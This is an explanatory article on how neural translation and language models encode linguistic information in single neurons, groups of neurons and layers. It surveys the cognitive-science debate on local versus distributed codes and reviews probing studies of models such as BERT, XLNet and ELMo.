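# Distributed and Localised Encoding of Information in Neural Translation and Language Models

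## What localised and distributed encoding mean

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as its translation, by passing lists of numbers through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Engineers choose the steps, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers used inside them, called weights. Training changes millions or billions of weights a little at a time until the outputs are good. Nobody decides where in the network to put the past tense, the gender of a noun or the capital of France, but a network that translates or answers well must still hold this information somehow. In localised encoding, one or a few parts of the network hold a piece of information. In distributed encoding, a pattern over many parts holds it, and each of those parts also serves other information.

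The difference between localised and distributed encoding matters for understanding or repairing a network. If one number inside a translation model represented tense, an engineer could monitor that number, set it to zero or change it to another value. If tense is a pattern over five hundred numbers that also encode the word's identity and its place in the sentence, the engineer has to find the pattern first, and changing it may alter the other information.

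### Layers, vectors and two kinds of neuron

A network represents each word (or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer, or stage of the computation, takes in a vector for each word and outputs a new one, called the word's hidden state at that layer. Those numbers must encode everything the network carries forward about the word.

Until about 2017, most neural translation systems used the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time. At each word, it combines the vector for that word with the hidden state from the previous word. It also keeps a second vector, the cell state, as a longer-lasting memory. Small sub-networks called gates output numbers between 0 and 1 that control, for each coordinate, how much of the old memory to keep, how much new material to write, and how much of the memory to pass into the hidden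 state. A single coordinate can therefore hold its value over a long stretch of text.

Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, and it has since replaced the LSTM nearly everywhere. It processes the words of its input in parallel. Each word has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to in two steps. First, attention heads move information between words. For word *i*, a head computes a query vector *q*ᵢ and compares it with a key vector *k*ⱼ for each word *j* available to it. It turns the scores *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*, where *d* is the length of these vectors, into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the words' value vectors. The feed-forward block then works on each word separately. It multiplies the word's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, often four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to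 each number in it, and multiplies the result by another matrix to restore the original length.

Either design can be used for translation or language modelling. A translation model has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into one hidden state per word, and a decoder, which produces the translation word by word, using attention to draw on those states. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, studied translation models built from two-layer LSTMs with 500 numbers in each hidden state. Each model was trained on 500,000 sentences from United Nations documents. A language model has no source sentence. Left-to-right models, such as the GPT models, predict each word from the words before it. Masked models, such as BERT, take a text with some words blanked out and predict those words from the context on both sides.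 A left-to-right model therefore computes a word's hidden state without access to the words that follow, so the state can carry only a prediction of them. In a masked model, as in most encoders, the words on both sides feed into the hidden state.

"Neuron" generally means one coordinate of an activation vector, but papers apply the word to different vectors. Bau and colleagues use it for a coordinate of the encoder's output, which is a hidden-state neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a unit inside a Transformer's feed-forward block, a feed-forward neuron, and describes this as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the residual stream and one that writes a result back. A feed-forward neuron has its own input and output weights, whereas every head and every feed-forward block in every earlier layer may have written to a given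 coordinate of a Transformer's residual stream. Evidence that single feed-forward neurons stand for single things is therefore not evidence that single hidden-state neurons do.

### What eight neurons can hold

Eight neurons, each either on or off, can represent 8 items if each item has its own neuron. If each item is represented by a different pair of neurons being on, they can represent 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 items. If any pattern of on and off can represent an item, they can represent 2⁸ = 256. The gap widens quickly as the number of neurons grows. For 500 neurons, the corresponding figures are 500, 124,750 and about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

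*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic account of the choice between these codes, and its definitions are still the usual ones. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern over many elements for each entity, and each element takes part in representing many entities. The chapter also compares how accurately the two codes represent continuous quantities, such as the position of a dot. In this comparison, each of *n* neurons responds to a zone of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions. If the zones are small and do not overlap, so that only one neuron responds to each place, accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of *n*. If the zones are large and overlap, accuracy grows as *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, even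 though each neuron responds to a wider range of positions. The gain depends on having few points present at once. When points crowd together, each zone contains several of them and the pattern no longer shows which are present.

The eight neurons run into the same trouble. Suppose the network has to keep two items in mind together. With one neuron per item, two neurons are on and there is nothing to puzzle over. With pairs, the items {1,2} and {3,4} switch on neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, and so do {1,3} with {2,4}, and {1,4} with {2,3}. Psychologists know this as the superposition catastrophe. (In current work on language models "superposition" means something else, the packing of more features than there are neurons into overlapping directions.)

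Besides representing more items with the same number of neurons, distributed codes help a network generalise. With one neuron per item, changing the weights leaving neuron 3 affects only the network's output for item 3. With pairs, item {1,2} shares a neuron with twelve of the other 27 items, so whatever the network learns about it also affects those twelve. This is useful when the items are similar, but causes interference when they are unrelated. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar pattern, the network will predict that they like onions too, without any extra mechanism. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not, the corrections cancel the effect of the neurons that all apes share, and the fact about onions becomes tied to the neurons that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

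Resistance to damage, often counted as another advantage of distributed codes, depends on redundancy, which means that the same information can be recovered from several separate sets of neurons. Either kind of code can have it. If one of the eight neurons is destroyed, the one-per-item code loses one item and the other seven are unaffected. In the pair code, seven items are each left with a single active neuron, but a reader that allows for the damage can still tell all 28 apart. In the full code, the 256 patterns collapse into 128, so every item becomes indistinguishable from one other. The full code spreads its items most thoroughly but does worst, because it leaves no patterns unused. A code that uses only 16 of the 256 patterns, chosen so that any two differ in at least four places, can still distinguish all 16 after the loss of any three neurons. A local code can also be made redundant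 by giving each of four items two neurons.

Hinton and colleagues showed how damage affects a trained network with some spare capacity. Their small network linked 20 three-letter strings to 20 arbitrary "meanings" through a middle layer of 20 units, each of which took part in many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit removed, it failed in 140 of 10,000 tests, and the failures were spread over several words. A network with one middle unit per word would have failed in about 500, all on the same word. In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced exactly the meaning of a different word. Hinton and colleagues also added noise to the connections, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. Accuracy on the other words recovered too. They considered this recovery characteristic of distributed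 encoding, since it would not occur in a network with a separate unit for each word.

### Localised relative to what?

So far the neurons have been given, and the only question was how to use them. There is a complication. Suppose a layer has two neurons, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the network records tense by moving the vector along the diagonal (1,1)/√2: a distance *s* = +1 for past and *s* = −1 for present. It records number along the other diagonal, (−1,1)/√2, with *t* = +1 for plural and *t* = −1 for singular. Then

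*x*₁ = (*s* − *t*)/√2 and *x*₂ = (*s* + *t*)/√2.

Neither neuron alone determines the tense. For example, when *x*₁ is zero, the word may be a past plural or a present singular. By any ordinary standard, the encoding of tense is distributed over both neurons. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same vectors new coordinates, *y*₁ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and *y*₂ = (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/√2. These simplify to *y*₁ = *s* and *y*₂ = *t*, so the code is now perfectly localised, with one neuron for tense and one for number. If the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, an engineer can build the opposite rotation into that matrix without changing the network's outputs.

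"Localised" is therefore short for "localised relative to a chosen set of parts". Those parts may be neurons, directions (fixed weighted combinations of neurons, like the diagonals above), attention heads or whole layers, and a property can be localised relative to one kind of part and distributed relative to another. For example, Hinton and colleagues expected the brain, where damage to different regions destroys different abilities, to have separate modules for separate kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each module.

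In some parts of a network, however, the choice of axes matters. A feed-forward block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, and the gates of an LSTM also act coordinate by coordinate. Rotating the axes at those points would change what the network computes, so there is some reason to expect meaning to align with single neurons. There is much less reason to expect this in the residual stream of a Transformer, because the blocks read from it and write to it through matrices that could compensate for almost any rotation. Bau and colleagues ranked directions as well as individual neurons when they looked for the important parts of their translation models.

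Whether an encoding is localised or distributed also depends on the choice of items. David Plaut and James McClelland illustrate this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* with a model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. They point out that the letter layer is localist relative to letters, because it has one unit for each letter in each position, but distributed relative to words, because each word activates several letter units and each of those units serves many words.

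### The debate in cognitive science

Psychologists debated these codes for thirty years before anyone looked for them in translation models. The 1986 chapter argued for distributed codes, and backpropagation, which became the standard training method soon afterwards, tended to produce networks whose inner units had no obvious meaning. Mike Page objected in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000) that his colleagues underrated models with dedicated units. He counts a model as localist if it contains localist representations, even if it also contains distributed ones. He requires each familiar item, such as a known word, to have at least one unit that responds more strongly to it than to any other item. That unit may also respond to similar items, but less strongly.

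Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, answered that theorists should train a network and see what code it learns rather than stipulate one in advance. In their experience, the code depends on the task. Networks learn dense, overlapping patterns when similar inputs call for similar outputs, as in reading English words aloud, and much sparser patterns for tasks without this regularity, such as putting names to faces. Plaut and McClelland also recalled a network that Hinton had trained on family trees. In some runs, single units stood for nationality or generation, but more often the meaningful features lay along the principal components of the activity, the directions in which it varies most, as with the two diagonals above.

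Bowers (2009) revived the argument in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, which used recordings from living brains to defend localist coding. Some neurons respond to a very narrow range of things, and Bowers took them as support for "grandmother cells", neurons dedicated to one familiar person or object. Plaut and McClelland (2010) doubted that such recordings could support this conclusion. One of the neurons at issue, the only one of its sort among 850, had responded strongly to a single face out of 27, but nobody could know how it would have responded to other faces. They thought it was a deeper problem to define what counts as one thing. People recognise a piece of toast that they have never seen before, so a toast neuron would have to stand for a class, and any class that a theorist picks will ignore distinctions that sometimes matter. Bowers insists in *The persistent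 and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory only ever concerned familiar items. That answers the objection about new faces but hardly the one about toast, since people can be familiar with toast without having seen a particular piece before.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) later took up the challenge to train networks and examine their codes, in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* They trained a network with 200 inner units to repeat lists of made-up three-sound words, drawn from 1,000 possible ones. When trained on 30 words, the network repeated those well but failed almost completely on new ones. Training on 300 words enabled it to handle new words very well. By examining the inner units and removing them one at a time, Bowers and colleagues found that the network had learned localist codes when it generalised.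 This counts against the view that generalisation needs distributed codes. It also fits the trouble with pairs, since localist codes can help a network keep apart the words it must hold at once. The result supports Plaut and McClelland's point that the code depends on the task. A whole translation or language model has to do many things at the same time, so there is no reason to expect it to use only one kind of code.

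### Reading, using and producing

Part of the trouble in this debate was that people asking where a network holds information meant different things. They could mean where an observer can read the information, where the network uses it to produce its output, or which weights produce the information and therefore store the knowledge when there is no input.

Plaut and McClelland's 2010 reply separates these with two examples. The retina contains all the visual information a person needs to recognise an object, but it cannot recognise anything, because later areas must first recast the information. Being able to read information at a place therefore doesn't prove that the task is done there. The other example, the reading model, shows that a distributed pattern of activity can come from localised knowledge. When the input is the word *time*, activity spreads over several letter units, but the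 knowledge that *time* is a word lies only in the connections between those letter units and one word unit, and removing that word unit removes the knowledge.

Even if a classifier can read a property from many neurons, the network may not encode that property in a distributed way. Page (2017) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee had recorded from 14 neurons in monkeys looking at faces. The number of faces they could tell apart from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they concluded that the code was distributed. Page built a localist network with one unit dedicated to each of 110 pictures of faces, and measured it in the same way, leaving out the unit for whichever picture was shown. The remaining units still carried information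 about the picture. Each added roughly 0.23 to 0.4 bits, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 in the monkeys, and the number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially. This happens because a unit tuned to one face responds more to similar faces than to dissimilar ones, so its activity carries information about all of them.

Page doubted that anyone could determine whether a brain uses localised or distributed encoding, because it would take recordings from most of the relevant cells while the animal saw most of the relevant stimuli. An artificial network removes the first of these difficulties. A researcher can record every neuron on millions of sentences, delete any of them, set any to a chosen value and rewrite the weights. Bau and colleagues switched off neurons in translation models and measured how much worse the translations became, and they presented their work as a contribution to this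 old debate.

Whether information looks localised or distributed can depend on whether we ask where it can be read, where it is used or where it is computed. Suppose two hidden-state neurons carry identical copies of a verb's tense, and the next layer gives the second copy a weight of zero. An observer can read tense from either neuron, but the network uses only the first, and the weights that compute the tense may be spread over every earlier layer. If the next layer instead uses both copies but needs only one, deleting either neuron leaves the output unchanged, so an experimenter who deletes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

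## Reading linguistic properties from single neurons and small groups

Finding where an observer can read information in a network is easier than finding where the network computes or uses it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of a word, such as its tense, from the network's activations. Early probes used a word's whole hidden state. They showed that translation and language models encode a great deal of grammar, but not how many neurons a probe needs to predict a given property. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) tried to measure that number.

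### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

Dalvi and colleagues used a method they call Linguistic Correlation Analysis to study LSTM translation models and language models. They ran 20,000 sentences through a trained model and recorded a vector *z*ᵢ of activations for each word *i*. In the translation models this vector has about 2,000 numbers, because the encoder has two layers, each with 500 neurons for each of the two directions in which it reads a sentence. Automatic taggers gave each word a label *l*ᵢ, such as "plural noun".

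The next step is to train a logistic-regression probe on these pairs. The probe has a list of weights *θ*ₗ for each label *l*, with one weight per neuron, and turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

*P*(*l* | *z*ᵢ) = exp(*θ*ₗ · *z*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*θ*ₖ · *z*ᵢ)

Training looks for the weights that minimise

*L*(*θ*) = −Σᵢ log *P*(*l*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ) + *λ*₁ Σ|*θ*| + *λ*₂ Σ*θ*²

The first sum is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The *λ*₁ term (L1) and the *λ*₂ term (L2) both penalise large weights, and their combination is called elastic net. They differ in how they treat neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 however the probe divides that weight. The L2 penalty is 1 if one neuron gets all of it, but only ½ if each gets half. L1 therefore gives no reason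 to keep both neurons, and it pushes the weights of weak neurons to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of neurons. L2 favours keeping correlated neurons together. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties because they expected a network to have both focused neurons and groups that share a function. They set both *λ*s to 0.00001, which lowered the accuracy of the probe for English part-of-speech tags by about half a point.

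The ranking for a single label sorts neurons by the absolute size of their weights. The ranking for a whole set of labels starts with the few neurons that together make up a small share of each label's total weight. The share is then raised step by step, and the neurons added at each step go at the end of the list.

They tested the ranking by keeping only the top or bottom 10% of neurons and setting the rest to zero. For English part-of-speech tags in the translation model, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8% with the top neurons and to 15.8% with the bottom ones. This gap says more about the probe than about the network, since any probe will fail without the inputs it weights most heavily. Dalvi and colleagues also trained new probes on the selected neurons alone, and these reached 89.1% with the top 10% and 80.6% with the bottom 10%. The 200 neurons at the end of the ranking thus still contain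 most of what a probe needs. (In the language models, the bottom neurons did much worse.)

### Months, nouns and what a count can mean

The number of neurons varied widely between properties. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues counted the top neurons that make up 25% of its total weight. In the translation models, months of the year needed only a couple. Full stops, question adverbs such as *where*, and German postpositions needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, and location names were also spread across many neurons. Closed classes, which have a small, fixed set of words, generally needed fewer neurons than open classes, which gain new words.

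Some neurons are easy to describe from the words that activate them most. One responds to the names of months, although *presidential* is also in its top ten. Another responds to *no*, *not*, *nothing* and *neither*, but also to *appeal*. A verb neuron is strongly positive for third-person present forms such as *supports* and strongly negative for past forms such as *misappropriated*. A position neuron's value rises from strongly negative at the start of a sentence to zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end.

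A high neuron count is harder to interpret. The several dozen neurons for nouns could form one pattern that involves all of them for every noun, or they could be several dozen localised codes for narrower classes, such as names of people or units of time, that linguists group together. Dalvi and colleagues found some signs of narrower classes. Certain neurons served all adjectives, while others served only comparatives or only superlatives. The study also found a single neuron for the future tense when it used coarse labels, but several when it used finer labels that separated singular and plural forms.

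Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, suggest distinguishing a distributed code from a set of specialised neurons by looking at which neurons are active together. In a language model, they found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, and only one of these was active for any given athlete. A probe for "athlete" therefore needs several neurons, even though each kind of athlete has its own. In a distributed code, several neurons would be active at once. But this check doesn't work for properties that combine others. If a model has one neuron for "female", one for "living" and one for "plays soccer", all three will be active for a living female soccer player, just as they would be in a distributed code.

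### Minimal sets in four language models

Two years later, in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to four larger models: ELMo, Transformer-ELMo, BERT and XLNet. ELMo is a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and Transformer-ELMo is its Transformer counterpart. XLNet is the same size as BERT but learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders.

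Durrani and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one vector, so that they could use a single probe to select from all of a model's neurons. They trained a probe on all the neurons, ranked the neurons, and then trained new probes on the top 1%, the top 2% and so on, until the accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's.

They did this for four kinds of label. Part-of-speech tags and semantic tags (such as "location" or "event") describe single words. Chunk labels mark where short phrases begin and continue. CCG supertags record what kinds of phrase a word can combine with, and so contain much of a sentence's grammatical structure. The table gives the number of neurons each probe needed and, in brackets, the number needed under a looser limit of two points.

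| Labels | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | Transformer-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (250) | 400 (250) | 430 (215) | 368 (153) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (250) | 400 (400) | 716 (286) | 307 (307) |
| Chunks | 1,000 (600) | 1,000 (600) | 860 (430) | 983 (614) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (698) | 1,500 (734) | 2,365 (716) | 1,014 (675) |

In BERT, 400 neurons gave 95.9% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, compared with 96.0% for all 9,984. Durrani and colleagues concluded that models localise properties of words in fewer neurons than they do syntax. These sizes are only a rough guide, though. The looser limit more than halves BERT's set for supertags, from 1,500 neurons to 698, and lowers test accuracy by only 0.6 points. Supertagging may also need more neurons because the ranking has to find some for each of its several hundred labels, compared with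 a few dozen for parts of speech.

Within each task, the differences between labels resembled those in the translation models. Interjections and the word *to* needed few neurons, while plural proper nouns needed many.

BERT and XLNet both needed 400 neurons for part-of-speech tags, but each tag in XLNet had a small set of neurons, mostly its own, while the sets in BERT were larger and overlapped. The totals can match because a shared neuron is counted only once. For example, forty tags could use 400 neurons in total if each had ten of its own, or if each had sixty drawn from a common pool. By the definitions of Hinton and colleagues, XLNet's code is closer to local and BERT's is more distributed.

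The neurons selected for part-of-speech and semantic tags came mostly from the lower layers, and those for supertags came mostly from the higher ones. The exception was BERT, which had useful neurons in every layer, though its middle layers contributed most to semantic tags and its final layers most to supertags. XLNet's input embeddings contributed almost nothing to any task. The neurons for some individual labels were in similar layers across models. Those for foreign words were in or near the last layer of all four models, and those for adjectives and locations were in the lowest layers.

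Durrani and colleagues argue that a joint probe shows more clearly which layers encode a property than a separate probe for each layer does. Earlier work had found that layer 1 of Transformer-ELMo was best for part-of-speech tags, with layers 2 and 3 almost as good. The joint probe clearly favoured layer 1, but some of that preference comes from the method. Each layer of a Transformer adds to the residual stream, so much of what is in layer 1 is still there in layer 2. A probe that is penalised for every weight will use the slightly better copy and ignore the other.

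### Small sets and spare copies

A probe can succeed with only 4% of the neurons even when the encoding is perfectly distributed rather than localised. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, and each is slightly more active for nouns than for verbs, by a fifth of the standard deviation of its random variation. If this variation is independent from neuron to neuron, a probe that adds up the activity of *k* neurons tells nouns from verbs with accuracy Φ(√*k*/10), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy is 54% with one neuron, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400, which is 4% of the network. Every neuron matters equally, and the network could be divided into 25 separate sets of 400 that would all do equally well.

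To tell a distributed code from a localised one, an experimenter has to compare the selected neurons with a random set of the same size, or with the remaining neurons. Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero, without retraining the probe. For part-of-speech tags, accuracy was 90.2% with the top neurons and 28.5% with random ones. For supertags, it was 75.1% with the top neurons and 71.1% with random ones, which they took as a sign of redundancy. The low score for parts of speech is weaker evidence, because the probe was never trained to work without the top neurons.

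The follow-up study *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) compared probes that used only the top 5% of neurons for part-of-speech tags with probes that used only the bottom 5%, about 500 neurons in each case. In BERT, the top neurons gave 96.0% accuracy and the bottom ones 94.9%. The figures were 96.7% and 95.3% in RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT, and 96.5% and 91.2% in XLNet. So the 400 neurons of the earlier study were enough, but in BERT almost any 500 would have been, including those ranked last.

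The follow-up mainly examined fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a general model further on one particular task. The top neurons remained almost as informative after fine-tuning, still giving at least 94.7% in all three models. The bottom neurons changed far more in some models than in others. After training on sentiment analysis, they gave 94.2% in BERT, 60.4% in RoBERTa and 35.2% in XLNet. After training to judge whether a sentence answers a question, they gave 94.6%, 84.3% and 10.3% respectively. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the most informative neurons also moved to lower layers, and probes on the upper layers did much worse than before. Fine-tuning had removed spare copies of the information in these two models, leaving it in fewer places, and a study of the top neurons alone would have missed this. Durrani and colleagues suggest that BERT kept its copies because its neurons each serve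 several properties, whereas XLNet could lose neurons that its new task did not need.

### Other ways of choosing the neurons

Redundancy also distorts a ranking of neurons by probe weight. If ten neurons carry identical copies of a signal and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them, the L2 term will give each a weight of 0.2. A less informative neuron without copies may get 0.5 and rank above all ten. The ranking also depends on how much each neuron's activation varies, because a neuron that varies less needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

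Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, preferred to select neurons by how well a probe performs with them. Trying every set is infeasible, because the 768 neurons of one BERT layer have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets. A greedy search needs less computation because it starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds whichever neuron helps most. Even so, choosing 50 neurons this way would mean training more than 37,000 ordinary probes.

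Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. It describes the vectors of all words with a given value *v*, such as "past tense", as a Gaussian cloud with mean *μ*ᵥ and covariance matrix *Σ*ᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value for a new vector *h*:

*P*(*v* | *h*) = *P*(*v*) *N*(*h*; *μ*ᵥ, *Σ*ᵥ) / Σᵤ *P*(*u*) *N*(*h*; *μ*ᵤ, *Σ*ᵤ)

Testing how well neurons 3 and 17 alone predict a linguistic property requires only entries 3 and 17 of each mean and the matching two-by-two block of each covariance matrix. This works for any subset of neurons because any part of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian.

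Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to the last layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages. Two neurons were enough to separate most English past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons captured most of the information the probe could find about a property such as case, gender or tense. For fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context, about 10 neurons were enough.

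The Gaussian probe's main weakness is its assumption that neuron values follow a Gaussian distribution. Adding a neuron can never reduce the true information in a set, but the probe's estimate often fell once the search reached neurons that broke this assumption. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) measured the problem by the share of the uncertainty about a property that a set of neurons removes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. For random sets of 500 neurons, the Gaussian probe averaged about −414, because it was sometimes wrong with extreme confidence. The paper's new linear probe scored 0.69. The researchers had trained it with varying sets of neurons switched off, so that the same weights would work for any subset.

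They also used this probe to compare languages. The 30 best neurons for number in English overlapped with those in Arabic, Polish, Portuguese and Russian more than chance would predict. Information about gender was more dispersed in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. So how widely a property seems to be spread depends partly on how many values it has.

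Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, did without a probe altogether. They average the vectors of all words that share a value *z* to get a mean *q*(*z*), and give neuron *j* the score

*r*ⱼ = Σ |*q*ⱼ(*z*) − *q*ⱼ(*z*′)|

where the sum runs over pairs of values. For singular and plural, this is just the difference between the neuron's average for singular words and its average for plural words. The method is very fast, and its results were the most consistent across languages. Of the 100 best neurons for number in Spanish and in French, 70 were the same, where chance would give 13.

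These selectors treat redundant copies differently. The difference of means gives every copy the same high score, while greedy search selects one and skips the others because they add no new information. Weights with an L2 term fall between the two, keeping the copies but ranking them lower. Two rankings can therefore differ substantially even when both correctly measure the same thing.

Gurnee and colleagues used a fourth approach, the *k*-sparse probe, which is a linear probe with at most *k* non-zero weights. They started with many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this with a smaller *k*, from 256 down to 1. When *k* was small, they could use an algorithm that finds the best set among the neurons that pass a first filter. They looked for more than 100 features in seven left-to-right language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion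 weights.

Unlike the others here, this study looked at feed-forward neurons, where there is more reason to expect single neurons to have a meaning. Parts of speech needed similar numbers of neurons in small and large models, while programming languages and facts about people tended to need fewer in the larger ones.

Follow-up checks by Gurnee and colleagues showed that neurons that detect a feature accurately can also respond to other things. The summed activity of three neurons picked out the phrase *social security* almost perfectly, yet each of the three also responded to many unrelated phrases. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers very well, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and the rest came from section headings. This was not apparent in the test results because headings were rare among the millions of words that are not titles. Gurnee and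 colleagues also point out that a search for the smallest set can miss redundant neurons. To find them all, a researcher would have to repeatedly remove the neurons already found and search again.

### Grammaticality in about ten neurons

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, included the comparison with random neurons in their design. To test whether language models distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones, they took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and corrupted each one by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence to tell the originals from the corrupted versions. The models were from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

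The probes worked on test sentences written by linguists, which contain much subtler errors. In one large test, each item is a pair such as *The cats licked themselves* and *The cats licked itself*. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probe picked out the grammatical sentence in 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the model's own probabilities. When both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible, the probabilities were better than the probe at picking out the plausible one. The English probe also beat the probabilities on most tests in six other languages. It therefore seems to measure something closer to grammaticality than to likelihood.

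To see how localised this information was, Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of all layers together and raised the L1 penalty until only about ten neurons (0.01%) had non-zero weights. A new probe trained on those ten still worked well. As a baseline, they trained probes on random sets of equally many neurons, with 30 sets for each size, and these probes also did clearly better than chance.

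The advantage of the selected neurons was largest for the smallest sets. Wang and colleagues found that the models spread information about grammaticality widely, but that some neurons have much more of it than others. If the information were spread evenly, ten selected neurons would do no better than ten random ones. In a localised code, where only a few neurons have the information, a random ten out of more than 100,000 would almost always include none of them. The selected neurons were in many layers, with a concentration in the last one.

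### What the probe adds

A probe's results can also mislead because the probe itself learns. A hidden state contains plenty of information about which word it belongs to. A probe can use this to learn a list of words and their usual tags, and will then seem to have found a representation of grammar. On the English data of Dalvi and colleagues, giving each word its most frequent tag was right 91.6% of the time, against 93.5% for the probe on the translation model. For the French labels that record details such as number and tense, the same method was right 89.5% of the time, against 88.0% for the probe.

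In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed selectivity as a measure of how much a probe's accuracy reflects what the network represents rather than the probe's ability to memorise words. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that *table* might always be 7 and *run* always 22, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the network represents the labels, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which label goes with each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

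In a 2020 study by Durrani and colleagues, a part-of-speech probe using all of BERT's neurons had an accuracy of 96.0% and a selectivity of 14.5 points, so it got about 82% of the random labels right. With the best 400 neurons, selectivity rose to 31.7 points. This is a good argument for small sets, since a probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorise. But the smaller probe still got about 64% of the random labels right, and a supertag probe using 1,500 neurons got about 77% of them right.

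Memorising also affects comparisons between rankings. Researchers had usually tested a ranking with the same probe that produced it, which Antverg and Belinkov call a pitfall because it confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate the two, they tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They used rankings from weights, the Gaussian search and the difference of means, along with each of these reversed and a random ranking. They ran all the combinations on three layers of multilingual BERT, for 13 grammatical properties in nine languages, which gave 156 cases.

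In almost half of the cases, the results were as expected, with every proper ranking beating the random one and the random one beating every reversed one. In many others, the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with the supposedly worst ones, than the linear probe did with its best. In a third group, where few informative neurons fitted the Gaussian assumption, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian probe. An experimenter who tested each ranking only with its own probe would have attributed the probe's performance to the ranking.

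The Gaussian probe usually had higher accuracy but, for all but the smallest sets of neurons, lower selectivity. It can memorise more because, for 50 neurons, it stores 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances for each value, while a linear probe stores 50 weights. It won with bad neurons in most of the part-of-speech cases, where many of the words are pronouns, articles and the like, which a probe can memorise.

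Antverg and Belinkov also found a fault in the original ranking by weights. It gave every label the same number of places, even if one label needed two neurons and another needed ten, so useless neurons ranked above useful ones. A minimal set from this ranking may therefore be larger than necessary. They instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels.

When Antverg and Belinkov held the probe fixed, the Gaussian search gave the best small sets of neurons, even for the linear probe, and the weights gave the best large ones. The difference of means usually came third, but it did best when they changed the selected neurons' values to see whether the model's predictions changed.

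## How information is spread over layers

A probe can also test a whole layer at a time. The experimenter trains one probe on each layer's output, using the same words and labels each time, and plots accuracy against depth. The curve doesn't clearly show where the network holds a property, because most of what a Transformer layer outputs comes from the layers below it.

### Why accuracy stays high after the work is done

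Let *h*₀ be a word's vector before the first layer and *u*ₖ what layer *k* adds to the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, the vector after layer *k* is

*h*ₖ = *h*₀ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₖ

Suppose layer 3 adds a vector *u*₃ that encodes the tense of a verb. Unless a later layer cancels it, *u*₃ remains part of every later vector, and a probe can read tense at layers 4, 10 and 30. Probe accuracy is then high throughout the upper network, even though only layer 3 added the information. The probes all read the same copy at successive stages, so the network has no spare copies to protect it from damage, and if layer 3 failed, all the readings would fail.

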